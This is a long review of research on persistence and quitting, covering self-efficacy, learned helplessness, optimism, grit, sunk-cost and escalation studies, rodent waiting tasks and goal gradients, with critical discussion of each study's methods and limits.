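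Multon, Brown and Lent (1991) combined 36 studies of students and found that self-efficacy correlated at 0.38 with academic performance and 0.34 with persistence. With a correlation of 0.34, about 61% of people with above-average self-efficacy would also be above average in persistence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A later meta-analysis (Robbins et al., 2004) found a similar correlation, 0.359, between academic self-efficacy and staying in college.

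These correlations don't show that confidence causes persistence, because students who have done well have good reason to feel confident and to stay in college. Studies that follow students over time also find that performance predicts later self-efficacy better than self-efficacy predicts later performance.

### When confidence reduces effort

To test whether confidence causes effort, researchers have to change people's confidence. In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) used Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on their guesses. According to *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy*, they raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students by setting the solutions of the first few puzzles to match the students' guesses, so they seemed to be doing very well. Those students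 then did worse on the next game.

Vancouver and his colleagues had predicted this from perceptual control theory, according to which people act to close the gap between where they think they are and where they want to be. An overconfident player thinks the gap is smaller than it is, so she takes less care. The theory can also explain why confident people do better in studies that compare people, while in several studies that follow the same person over time, she does worse when she is more confident. Able people are more confident and more successful, but a person whose ability stays the same may relax when her confidence rises.

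Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in 2003 that nine meta-analyses supported a positive effect of self-efficacy. They also argued that people create gaps as well as close them, because confident people set themselves harder goals. Vancouver lists Bandura's specific criticisms on an Ohio University web page. Bandura objected that the players' goals varied too little to test how goals affect performance. If so, Mastermind gave confident players little chance to show the benefit he expected. He also doubted that players could judge their own ability when the pattern changed at random in every game. Vancouver answered that some things stay the same from one game to the next, and that every measure of a belief is imperfect.

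Bandura's appeal to the meta-analyses doesn't settle the matter, because most of the studies behind them are correlational, and Vancouver's explanation also predicts a positive correlation across people. The objection about goals is stronger, since someone who can only solve a puzzle or fail has no harder goal to choose. In a 2014 experiment, Vancouver et al. compared people with different levels of induced self-efficacy. The more confident people were less motivated and did worse work on each task, but took on more tasks, apparently because they spent less effort on each. Whether confidence seems to help therefore depends on whether researchers measure the number of tasks or the quality of the work.

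*Adapting for Success* (Olenick, 2017) describes a model from Vancouver and colleagues that can accommodate both effects. Someone with very low self-efficacy doesn't try. Once she is confident enough to try, more confidence makes her think the task needs less effort. This closely resembles motivational intensity theory. For example, if success is worth 8 units of effort to her and she thinks the task needs 10, she won't start. With more confidence, she may think it needs 7 and put in 7. With still more, she may think it needs 3, put in 3, and fall short if it actually needs 5.

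This model seems to explain the evidence best so far. It suggests that Bandura is right about whether people start or abandon a task, while Vancouver is right about how hard they work in between. However, Olenick's account concerns how people allocate effort, not how long they persist at an impossible task.

### Learning that nothing works

People can also lose confidence by learning that their actions make no difference. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, divided 96 students into 12 groups of eight. In some groups, students heard a loud tone 45 times. Some could stop it by pressing a button four times, others heard the same tones but had a button that did nothing, and the rest only listened. In the other groups, students looked at cards showing pairs of patterns. Some solved problems in which they had to work out which feature, such as a square border,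 the experimenter had chosen as correct. Others tried the same task, but their problems had no answers. The experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" on a fixed schedule, whatever they chose, and rejected their final answers. The rest looked at the cards without trying to solve anything.

All the students then received tasks they could do. Half could stop a tone by sliding a knob from side to side, and the other half had up to 100 seconds for each of 20 five-letter anagrams. The letters were always scrambled in the same order ("triad" became IARDT), so a student who noticed the pattern could solve the rest quickly.

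Students with a useless button were worse at stopping the tone in the new task and worse at anagrams. Insoluble pattern problems also made students worse at stopping the tone, but did not significantly affect their anagram solving. Hiroto and Seligman then repeated the anagram test with four insoluble problems instead of three and found a deficit. Their abstract reports helplessness in all four of the original experiments, although only three produced it. The evidence that insoluble problems harm later anagram solving is weak, because each group had eight students and the effect appeared only after the procedure was changed.

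Hiroto and Seligman concluded that the students had learned to expect their actions to have no effect, and carried this expectation over to a very different task. The transfer from the tone to the anagrams supports this conclusion, since pressing a useless button shouldn't make it physically harder to rearrange letters. But the students couldn't choose to leave an anagram early, and all the groups said they had tried equally hard. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people perform worse after uncontrollable failure than that they quit.

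The students may also have learned to distrust the experimenter, who had told them they could do something to stop the tone. After searching for a solution that did not exist, they had reason to doubt that the next task had one. Hiroto and Seligman say that no student seemed to have guessed the purpose of the study, but a student could lose trust without guessing it. They also acknowledge that the students saw both tasks as part of the same experiment, so the study did not show whether any helplessness lasted outside the laboratory.

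A later experiment suggests that the effect depends on what people blame for their failure. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) compared depressed and non-depressed students who had worked on solvable, unsolvable or no problems. Students who had worked on unsolvable problems did worse on a later anagram task, as did depressed students. But depressed students improved markedly when they blamed the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. Someone who blames a problem's difficulty expects to do worse only on that problem, while someone who blames her own ability expects to do worse on every problem.

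In 2016, Seligman and Steven Maier revised part of the theory. They concluded from research on animals that passivity is the default response to prolonged distress, and that animals instead learn that they have control. The revision concerns the mechanism more than the behaviour, and the human puzzle experiments don't test it.

### Confident people who leave sooner

If confidence makes people persist, confident people should spend the most time on impossible tasks. In many experiments they did, but the participants usually had nothing else to work on. In *Optimism and self-mastery predict more rapid disengagement from unsolvable tasks*, Aspinwall and Richter (1999) gave 96 students 20 minutes and a set of seven unsolvable anagrams. Some students also got 14 solvable anagrams after these.

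Most students with only the unsolvable set worked on it until time ran out. When the solvable set was available and students could not return to earlier anagrams, those who were optimistic or felt in control of their lives left the unsolvable set nearly four minutes sooner than the others. Optimists also tended to do better on the solvable anagrams if the experimenters had said these tested a different aspect of verbal intelligence. A student who believed this could treat her earlier failures as irrelevant to the new set.

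(The anagrams were not all unsolvable. In a list of their materials, Aspinwall and Richter note that "ocesh" can be rearranged as "chose", although no participant found it, and that the entry may be a typing error.)

An optimist may leave sooner because she expects to do well at the next task, which raises O as well as p. There is also a less obvious reason, which follows from the distinction between believing in oneself and believing that the puzzle has a solution. Take two people who are both 90% sure that an anagram has a solution. One thinks that each attempt would then have a 50% chance of finding it, and the other thinks 20%. After five failures, Bayes' rule leaves the confident solver only 22% sure that there is a solution, while the doubtful one is still 75% sure, because she expected to fail several times anyway. If both need a 10% chance on the next attempt to make it worthwhile,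 the confident solver quits after six failures and the doubtful one after ten. (The numbers are again only illustrative.)

Self-efficacy can therefore make someone quit sooner when she isn't sure that a task is possible. If she is confident in her ability and certain that the task is possible, she can only blame bad luck for her failures, so she keeps trying. An agent whose test keeps failing also has to judge both its own ability and whether the task is feasible. Aspinwall and Richter's results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the study did not separate students' beliefs about the anagrams from their hopes for the next set.

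Optimism doesn't always help people stop. Haynes et al. (2006) describe research in which optimistic gamblers kept expecting to win after a series of losses and did not reduce their bets. In a game of pure chance, past losses are not evidence about the odds of the next bet, so they need not correct a gambler's excessive optimism. Repeated failure at an anagram is evidence that further attempts may fail too, which gives an optimist who pays attention to it a reason to quit.

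### Grit

Another possibility is that some people are more persistent than others. Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2007) called this trait grit and defined it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. According to National Numeracy's *Grit*, gritty people keep going when disappointment or boredom would lead others to quit. Researchers usually measure grit with a questionnaire. Willingham (2016) describes a version with eight statements, four about perseverance, such as "I finish whatever I begin", and four about whether a person's interests stay the same.

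Duckworth and colleagues found that grit predicted, among other things, how far adults had gone in education, whether cadets stayed at the West Point military academy and how well children did in the National Spelling Bee. On average, grit accounted for 4% of the differences in success between people.

Grit may be partly a matter of belief. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul consider a graduate student who leaves academia after a series of journal rejections and an athlete who turns to coaching after another hamstring injury. They argue that describing such people as giving in to temptation is misleading. Rejections and injuries are evidence about the chance of success, and Morton and Paul suggest that a gritty person stays confident despite it. In the baseline rule, her p falls more slowly after each failure. This helps her if early failures are common on the way to success, but hurts her if the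 goal is unattainable.

In *Much Ado about Grit*, Credé, Tynan and Harms (2016) combined 88 samples totaling 66,807 people and concluded that grit mattered much less than its supporters had claimed. According to NPR's *MacArthur 'Genius' Angela Duckworth Responds To A New Critique Of Grit* (2016), the correlation between grit and academic success was 0.18, compared with about 0.50 between SAT scores and college performance.

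Credé and his colleagues also found that grit overlapped heavily with conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being organised, hard-working and self-controlled. *An Embedding-Based Semantic Analysis Approach* reports that the correlation they found was 0.84. This 2025 study used grit and conscientiousness to test software that detects overlapping questionnaires, because many researchers already doubted that the two were distinct. *Beyond standardized measures* adds that, in the data Credé and colleagues analysed, overall grit explained almost none of the differences in academic performance once they took conscientiousness into account. The perseverance statements did explain some of the differences, and predicted performance better than the statements about consistent interests.

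They also found a mistake in an influential claim about West Point. Duckworth and Patrick Quinn wrote in 2009 that cadets with grit scores one standard deviation above average were "99% more likely to complete summer training". That figure was the increase in the odds of completing training, not in the probability. If 95% of cadets complete training, 19 finish for each one who leaves. If 97.5% complete it, 39 do, so the odds roughly double while the completion rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

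Duckworth told NPR that Credé was right about the wording, but that the tables were correct and she had not meant to mislead. She accepted that the effect of grit was small to medium, and said that grit belongs to the conscientiousness family but still predicts some things independently. She also said that some experiments to increase students' grit had worked. Credé was more doubtful, telling Iowa State University (2016) that schools know how to teach study skills and reduce test anxiety, but that he wasn't sure they could increase grit.

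More recent evidence gives Duckworth some support. *Grit and Chronic Pain*, a 2025 study, found a correlation of only 0.46 between grit and conscientiousness, and grit explained differences in pain-related outcomes that other measures did not. The correlation is lower than Credé's partly because Credé's figure corrects for measurement error. In sport, *Associations of growth mindset, grit, and self-compassion with subjective vitality* reports that grit helps predict some outcomes, but not others, beyond what related traits predict.

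### Gritty people and hard anagrams

Gale Lucas and colleagues (2015) ran the study most directly relevant to quitting. According to USC's *If the going gets tough, when should the tough give up?* (2015), 426 students had 20 minutes to solve as many anagrams as they could, and each correct answer earned them a chance to win $100. *Against grit* (2015), from kitchen table math, reports that 16 of the anagrams had no solution and 21 were very difficult, such as "kismet". The best strategy was to skip these, but grittier students attempted fewer anagrams overall, which suggests that they got stuck on the hard ones. Slow solvers would also attempt fewer, so this is indirect evidence that grittier students persisted too long.

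Other experiments by the same researchers are more direct. In a computer game they had rigged, grittier people worked harder when they were losing but not when they were winning. They were also more likely to carry on with a losing game even though they risked leaving with nothing (Government Executive, 2015). Lucas and colleagues found that grittier people had more positive feelings and expectations about the task, which partly explained why they stayed. This fits Morton and Paul's view that grit involves holding on to one's confidence.

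Studies that used other tasks disagree about whether grit scores predict persistence. *Grit Trumps Talent?* (Gerhards and Gravert, 2015) found that people with higher scores were less likely to shirk when solving anagrams, even after accounting for ability and self-control. Kalia et al. (2018) describe an earlier study in which people who scored higher on perseverance put more effort into anagrams, while those who scored higher on consistency of interests showed weaker physical signs of effort. But *Grit Is Not Correlated with Time Spent Working on Anagram Problems* (Miller, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between grit and time spent among 397 science and engineering students. It is a conference poster with a very short abstract, and time spent on anagrams, like Steimke's measure, partly reflects skill.

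Bazley, Jannati and Korniotis (2021), in *Grit, Loss Aversion, and Investor Behavior*, found that grit made people more willing to sell losing investments, and that gritty investors ended up with about 7% more wealth than a control group. An investor who sells a bad share can still pursue the long-term goal of becoming richer, so persevering may require selling. A student who skips an anagram can also still pursue the larger goal of winning money, yet Lucas's gritty students seem to have skipped too few. The investors and students may have differed in what they took their goal to be, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

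### What a grit score can predict about one decision

The Association for Psychological Science's *True Grit* raises the question of whether persistence over seconds or minutes in a laboratory reflects the same trait as commitment over years. Määttänen and colleagues found only a small overlap between persistence at anagrams, ice water and other tasks, so there is little reason to assume that it does.

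Even if the trait is the same, a questionnaire should predict a person's average behaviour better than any single decision. If a grit score correlated at 0.15 with persistence on any one occasion, and persistence on any two occasions correlated at 0.20, the score would correlate at about 0.31 with average persistence over 25 occasions, because luck, mood and differences between tasks partly cancel out. The score might help a teacher choose students for a four-year course, but it would be little help in predicting who will give up on tonight's homework.

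Scores from different places are also hard to compare, because people tend to rate themselves against those around them. *Large Studies Reveal How Reference Bias Limits Policy Applications of Self-Report Measures* (Lira, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022), which Duckworth co-wrote, examines this tendency. A hard-working student at a school full of hard-working students may give herself a lower score than she would elsewhere, even though she is no more likely to quit.

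About 95% of all West Point cadets completed summer training, compared with 98% of the grittiest. The academy could therefore expect about 50 of 1,000 typical cadets to leave and only 20 of 1,000 very gritty ones, a difference that could matter for planning. But anyone who predicted that a particular cadet would stay would be right about 95% of the time without seeing a grit score, and the score can't be used to identify which of the very gritty cadets will leave.

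A trait can also have opposite effects in different situations. In Feather's study, anxious men persisted longer than hopeful ones at a puzzle they thought was very difficult, but gave up sooner at one they thought was easy. In Aspinwall and Richter's study, optimists left impossible anagrams early when they had others to try, whereas people with similar beliefs had stayed longer in earlier studies with a single impossible task. Predicting when people will give up on an anagram therefore requires knowing whether they think it has a solution and what they could do next, as well as how persistent they say they are.

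## Sunk costs and escalation: error or partly rational?

Someone who has spent an hour on an anagram may carry on because she doesn't want to have wasted the hour, though under the baseline rule that hour shouldn't count. The sunk-cost effect is this tendency to continue because of time or money already spent, and psychologists usually treat it as a mistake. Some economists reply that a perfectly rational person would often do the same.

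Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of two friends with tickets to a football game on the day of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a radio contest and wants to stay home. The other paid $12 for his and insists on going. Both would watch the same game in the same snow, and neither can get any money back, so the $12 should not affect whether they go.

### Responsibility for a failing choice

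Escalation of commitment is a related tendency to invest further in a failing course of action, especially one the investor chose. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied it with 240 business students who played a company's financial officer. The company had $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that another officer had chosen it.

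The students then saw how both divisions had done in the years since. In one version, the division that got the money had become profitable and the other was still losing money. In the other, the results were reversed. Each student then had another $20 million to divide between the divisions.

In Staw's experiment, students gave far more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people invest more in a bad decision to prove to themselves or others that it was a good one. The money already spent can't explain the difference, because the company had put the same $10 million into the division regardless of who chose it.

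However, a student who picked a division presumably had some reason to think it was the better one, and a student who inherited the choice might not have agreed. The experimenter controlled who got to choose but didn't control for what the students believed about the divisions. The students also saw only past results, which don't show how much another million dollars would earn. More research might help a struggling division the most.

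The effect may also be short-lived. Staw and Fox (1977) had students make three decisions in a row after a project began to fail. Those responsible for the project cut its funding sharply after the first decision, and the escalation disappeared.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. They found no escalation, and participants invested more in whichever division looked more promising. The sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.26, so they would probably have noticed a large one. They left out the step in which Staw had the students who made the first choice briefly justify it in writing. A defender of self-justification could argue that this step is what commits people to a decision.

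Other replications have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that didn't find it in a marketing task, and one that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's online record of replications, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failure and one mixed result. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw.

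Meta-analyses have covered a much wider range of studies. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) included personal, business, political and gambling decisions. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) separated decisions about whether to invest more in a project from decisions about whether to use something already paid for. But averaging many studies can't show that continuing was a mistake if the people in them had other good reasons to continue.

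### Theatre tickets and unfinished planes

Arkes and Blumer tested whether people use something more when they have paid more for it. The ticket seller randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater either the normal $15 or a discounted $13 or $8, and explained the discounts as a promotion. The researchers then counted how many tickets each person used, excluding six people who were buying as couples.

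| Price paid | People | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than those who had paid less in the first half of the season, which lasted six months. This result is important because the buyers spent real money. Chance also decided the price, so those who paid more were not simply keener on theatre.

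The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Price had no significant effect in the overall analysis. The groups differed significantly only when the researchers compared them directly for the first half of the season, using a one-sided test. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, although it left people with a much smaller sunk cost. Perhaps any discount made people suspect that the plays were selling badly.

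The other experiments were questionnaires for students. In the best-known one, students imagined they were president of an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that is also invisible to radar and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish the plane. In a version where the company had not yet started, only 10 of 60 (17%) would spend $1 million on building one.

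A plane that costs $1 million in total might be a poor one, so Arkes and Blumer ran the second story again with a cost of $10 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes. But this comparison has a new problem, because finishing the first plane costs about a tenth as much as building the second. In one comparison the finished products differ, and in the other the remaining costs do. A fairer test would offer a company that has spent nothing the chance to finish somebody else's plane for $1 million. (Nearness to completion may also matter in its own right.)

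Another questionnaire has a similar problem. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan, which Arkes and Blumer attribute to its larger sunk cost. In a later version, students imagined that they had won a free trip to either destination. The prices were the same, and they again expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. They had spent nothing, yet 44 of 86 (51%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treat this as a test of whether it matters whose money is at stake. A simpler interpretation is that many students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, and that sunk costs had little effect on their choice.

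The ski result also varied a lot between samples. When Arkes and Blumer gave the original question to another 181 students, to see whether economics courses reduced the effect, only 61 (34%) chose Michigan. The courses made no difference, as the share was 33% among students in an economics class who had learned about sunk costs that semester and 36% among psychology students who had never taken economics.

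### Self-justification, losses and waste

Arkes and Blumer changed the plane story to test how much personal responsibility matters. When the unfinished plane belonged to another company, 37 of 58 students (64%) would finish it, compared with 85% when students imagined being the company's president. Self-justification can explain the drop, but not why so many still wanted to finish a plane that was not their responsibility.

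The economist Richard Thaler explained sunk-cost effects with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In this theory, each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so someone who has already lost a lot would be hurt only a little by losing a bit more, but greatly relieved to win some of it back.

In the football example, suppose that losing x dollars causes √x units of pain, the game gives 4 units of pleasure, and sitting in the blizzard is as bad as losing $16. The friend with the free ticket gains 4 and loses √16 = 4 by going, so he has no preference between going and staying home. If the other friend paid $9 for his ticket, staying home leaves him at −√9 = −3 and going leaves him at 4 − √(9 + 16) = −1, so he goes. This result holds only if he still counts the ticket as a loss when he decides. Once he has accepted that the money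 is gone, he has no preference either.

Arkes and Blumer prefer a third explanation, that people don't want to appear wasteful. They tested it with a story about two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5. Both are hot, and the student can eat only one. The effect was small, since 66 of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. The student has no bad decision to justify and no chance of winning anything back, so the other two explanations do little to explain this result.

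The three explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when the circumstances change:

- If people are justifying themselves, a new manager who takes over a failing project should find it easy to stop.
- If losses make people take risks, they should also gamble more on things unrelated to the loss. Arkes and Blumer cite a finding that bets on long shots at a racetrack are most popular in the last race of the day, when many people have lost money.
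- If people want to avoid waste, past spending should sometimes make them spend less.

They tested the last prediction with a story about a printing company that has just spent $200,000. A bankrupt competitor then offers it a better printing press for $10,000. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77%) said they would buy the press. When it had gone on a new press, only 43 of 81 (53%) did, although the competitor's press offered the same percentage improvement in both stories. In the second story, buying it would make the first press look like a waste. The result also fits self-justification, because the student chose the first press in the story, but it does not fit a willingness to take risks after a loss.

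Arkes continued this work in 1996 with three studies of how people avoid waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reports that two of the three replicated. In one of them, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

### Real choices, and time instead of money

Białek and colleagues describe a study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) that tested the same people on hypothetical and real decisions. Participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the hypothetical stories and the reverse effect when they made real choices. This is a serious problem for the sunk-cost literature, which relies heavily on hypothetical stories.

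Another experiment with real choices did find the sunk cost effect. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work at a task to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Yet 23% kept the ticket they had earned. People often value a thing more once they own it, however they got it, and Ronayne and colleagues estimate that this explains about a third of the effect. About 15% of participants may therefore have kept their ticket because of the work they had done. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were less likely to keep the worse ticket.

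Offering to swap a ticket for a better one is a good test because participants have no sensible reason to refuse. The old ticket can't turn out to be the better choice, and nobody is short of money to finish a project. Most participants accepted the swap, so the experiment suggests that only a minority of people make a real error.

Soman (2001) concluded that people are less affected by time they have already spent than by money, and Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to replicate his studies in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. If he is right, people may find it easier to give up on an anagram, where they lose only time and effort, than studies of tickets and investments suggest.

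Time is also harder to study than money, because it can provide information that money doesn't. The price of a football ticket doesn't help predict the weather, but the time a person has already waited can change how much longer they should expect to wait, as in McGuire and Kable's model. Arkes and Blumer therefore accept that waiting for a bus is not a pure case of the sunk-cost effect.

### Good reasons to take past spending into account

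In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it is often rational for people to consider what they have already spent, because past spending can carry information, affect their reputation or leave them with less to spend on anything else. All three effects fit the baseline rule because they change the chance of success, the reward or the outside option.

A rational manager can seem to fall for sunk costs by favoring projects that are already funded, when the funding is actually evidence that those projects are good. Suppose half of all project ideas are good, and a company reviews ideas and funds only those that pass. If 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones pass, a funded project is 80% likely to be good, while an unreviewed idea is 50% likely to be good.

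Now a rival launches a competing product, which is three times as likely if a project is bad. By Bayes' rule, the funded project is now 57% likely to be good and the new idea only 25%. Either would cost another $4 million and return $10 million if it is good, so it is worth funding only if it is more than 40% likely to be good. The manager therefore continues the old project and rejects the new one. She would make the same decision if the earlier money had come from somebody else, because she is relying on the project having passed the review. But an observer who knew only the remaining costs and the news about the rival would think that she couldn't bear to abandon the money already spent.

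The students who read about the plane may have reasoned like this. Arkes and Blumer asked a new group to estimate the chance that the plane would be a financial success. The average was 41% for the unfinished plane and 34% for the one not yet started. They call the first estimate inflated, but a company that has spent $10 million on a plane presumably had some reason to believe in it. We can't tell from the estimates whether students inferred this from the spending or were looking for an excuse to continue.

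A limited budget can have a similar effect without any new information. For example, two managers might each have a half-finished project that needs $4 million more and will return $6 million. Either could instead start a better project that costs $10 million and returns $15 million. The first manager has spent $8 million of her $12 million budget, so she can only afford to finish the old project. The second inherited her project for nothing and still has $12 million. She can't afford both projects, so she drops the old one and starts the better one. Both managers choose correctly, but only the one who has already spent money stays with the worse project.

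There is good evidence that continuing can help a person's reputation. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people and finds that people who escalate their commitment are trusted more. In a dissertation covering four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers also rated them as warmer, more confident and more competent than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, observers preferred people who declined to invest. A manager who finishes a poor project may therefore lose money but gain a reputation for keeping commitments.

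This explanation predicts that the effect should weaken when nobody is watching. It is less convincing for a person choosing a TV dinner alone in her kitchen, though she may still want to think well of herself. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* describes participants who stuck with a solution they had worked on even though another one gave them a better chance of winning money, and suggests that doing so protected their sense of competence. In the baseline rule, that sense of competence would be part of R. As with Hockey's effort budget, though, researchers would have to measure it separately from the choice it is meant to explain.

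These explanations don't easily explain the theatre study's result. The study set ticket prices at random, so paying more was no sign of liking theatre more. Few people would have known what a ticket holder paid, and a $2 discount is too small to change anyone's budget for the season. The result needs a much larger replication, but if it is reliable, it is some of the best evidence that sunk costs affect people who have nothing to gain from considering them.

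### Waiting rats, mice and people

If other animals show the sunk-cost effect, worries about reputation or looking wasteful can't be the whole explanation. In 2018, Sweis and colleagues reported that mice, rats and humans are all sensitive to sunk costs. In a task called Restaurant Row, the rodents ran round a square track with a different flavour of food at each of four sites. At each site they learned how long the wait would be and could move on or accept it, with the option of leaving at any time. People did a similar task on a computer, waiting for short videos of subjects such as kittens or bike accidents. Both rodents and people had a limited total time, so waiting at one site left less time for the others.

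Sweis and colleagues found that mice, rats and humans with the same time left to wait were more likely to stay until the end if they had already waited longer.

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that this pattern would appear even if past waiting had no effect on anyone. They imagine an economist who queues for coffee every morning. On some days she badly wants her favourite coffee, and on others she wants it less and soon gives up. The days when she has already waited a long time are therefore mostly days when she badly wants the coffee. Medical researchers call this problem attrition bias, which arises when patients who drop out of a trial differ from those who stay.

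Selection bias can make a person in a queue look more committed after a longer wait, even if waiting doesn't change her chance of leaving on a given day. Suppose she is keen on half of all days, and her chance of leaving in any minute is 10% on a keen day and 50% on other days. If she has just joined the queue and has one minute to go, she has a 70% chance of staying to the end. If she has already waited three minutes and has one minute to go, her chance of staying is 84%, because there is now an 85% chance that it is a keen day.

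Ott and colleagues built a model of the rodents' task with no sunk-cost effect in it. An agent has a usual limit h on how long it will wait, but the limit varies from trial to trial and drifts during the wait. If O is the wait on offer and W is the agent's current limit, then

W₀ = h + noise, and the agent accepts if W₀ > O

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + noise, and the agent leaves if Wₜ < O − t

The agent compares its limit only with the time that remains, O − t, as a rational agent should. In the simulation its usual limit was 18 seconds. An agent that has waited 20 seconds and has 5 left must have accepted a 25-second offer, which it would do only on a trial when its limit was unusually high, whereas an agent just starting a 5-second wait would have accepted that offer on almost any trial. After a million simulated trials, the model produced the same pattern Sweis and colleagues had found.

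Sweis and colleagues also found that animals were more likely to stay the longer they had waited after accepting an offer, but not the longer they had spent deciding whether to accept it. They argued that if a general difference in patience explained everything, both kinds of time should be linked to staying. Ott and colleagues reply that the two decisions probably involve different processes. An animal may take a long time to decide because the choice is hard or because it isn't paying attention, and neither would necessarily make it more patient later.

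The criticism shows that the pattern is not evidence of a sunk-cost effect, but there could still be one. Ott and colleagues don't claim that their model explains all of the behaviour, and they note that the apparent effect grows somewhat more steeply with waiting time in the real data than in the model. The difference could be due to a true sunk-cost effect or to animals judging longer times less accurately.

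They suggest changing the remaining wait to a new random length at a random moment. In their simulations, this removed the false effect but still revealed a real one when they added it to the model. But the test assumes that the first offer has no lasting influence. If patient animals stay patient after the change, those that have waited longest will again be the most patient. It might be safer to lock the exit for a random length of time, so that no animal could drop out before it opened.

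The same problem may affect some other animal research. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* reports that, with the same number of lever presses left in a long series, mice were more likely to finish if they had already made more presses. But mice that wanted the food more would also have been more likely to get that far. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* reports the effect in monkeys, whose persistence is unlikely to be an attempt to defend a public commitment.

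### People who almost never quit

In another human version of the task, people rarely quit. Huynh, Alstatt and colleagues (2021), in *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, had people walk round a virtual square track and choose whether to wait for four-second videos (the Movie Row) or for sweets and snacks (the Candy Row). To accept an offer, they usually had to step onto a platform and look at the screen. In versions after the first, people left early in only 0.7% of cases after accepting, and 62 of 296 people ever did so in their first session.

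Huynh and colleagues still report a sunk-cost effect. Among people who had just started waiting, the chance of staying to the end fell by about half a percentage point for every ten seconds added to the wait, but it did not clearly fall among those who had already waited ten seconds. This difference is tiny, and the analysis follows Sweis and colleagues, so it has the same attrition problem.

The low rate has several possible explanations. People had already turned down most of the offers they didn't want, so few had reason to regret accepting. Huynh and colleagues suggest that some may not have realised they could leave, despite the instructions. Some online participants said they preferred long waits because they could do something else in the meantime. By the researchers' measure they were still on the task, but they gave up very little by waiting.

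Because so few people quit, Huynh and colleagues also looked for sunk costs earlier in the task. People often drifted to one side of the corridor before they saw the next offer. Those who had drifted towards the waiting area accepted more bad offers, and those who had drifted towards the exit skipped more good ones. The researchers interpret this as an effect of the effort already spent on moving to one side. But someone near the exit also has less far to walk to reach it, so she may skip an offer to avoid further walking rather than because of the walking she has already done.

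## Nearness to the goal

The unfinished plane in Arkes and Blumer's story had used most of its budget, but it was also 90% complete. The students who wanted to finish it may have cared more about being nearly done than about the money already spent. Psychologists use the term "goal gradient" for the rise in effort or speed as a goal gets nearer.

### From rats to coffee cards

The behaviourist Clark Hull predicted in 1932 that rats in a maze would run faster as they got closer to the food. In 1934 he tested this on a straight runway with electrical contacts that timed the rats over each six-foot section, and they did speed up. The pattern on a 20-foot runway looked like a compressed version of the one on a 40-foot runway, which suggests that the rats' speed depended on the fraction of the runway left rather than the distance in feet.

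Clear evidence from people came much later. Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) point out that earlier human studies had mostly measured responses such as heart rate, which don't bring a goal nearer. They studied a university café where customers got one stamp per visit for buying coffee and a free coffee after ten stamps. The stamps had serial numbers, so the researchers could work out when customers had bought each coffee.

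On 949 completed cards, the average gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the first gap to the last. Customers took 24.6 days to fill a card, nearly five days less than if they had kept to their initial pace.

A growing coffee habit could also shorten the gaps, but it would not disappear when a customer started a new card. Among 110 customers who filled two cards, the last two gaps on the first card averaged 2.2 and 2.1 days. The first two gaps on the second card rose to 3.1 and 2.7 days, and then the customers sped up again. Another 42 customers slowed down as their cards filled. Their cards earned no free coffee, and they received $20 for taking part however much they bought.

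The 20% figure probably overstates how much customers in general speed up, because it comes only from people who finished their cards. Someone who lost interest halfway would have slowed down and never handed in a card. Kivetz and colleagues bought back 73 unfinished cards, which customers had held for an average of 65 days, and found no steady acceleration.

The same researchers found a gradient in a more laborious task. Members of a music website earned a $25 gift certificate for rating 51 songs, which took about four minutes each. As they got closer to the certificate, they visited the site more often and rated more songs per visit.

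### Why the last steps are worth more

Some of this is what a rational person would do. If a reward R comes only at the end, k steps remain, and each step costs c in effort and O in lost alternatives, she should continue while

R > k(c + O)

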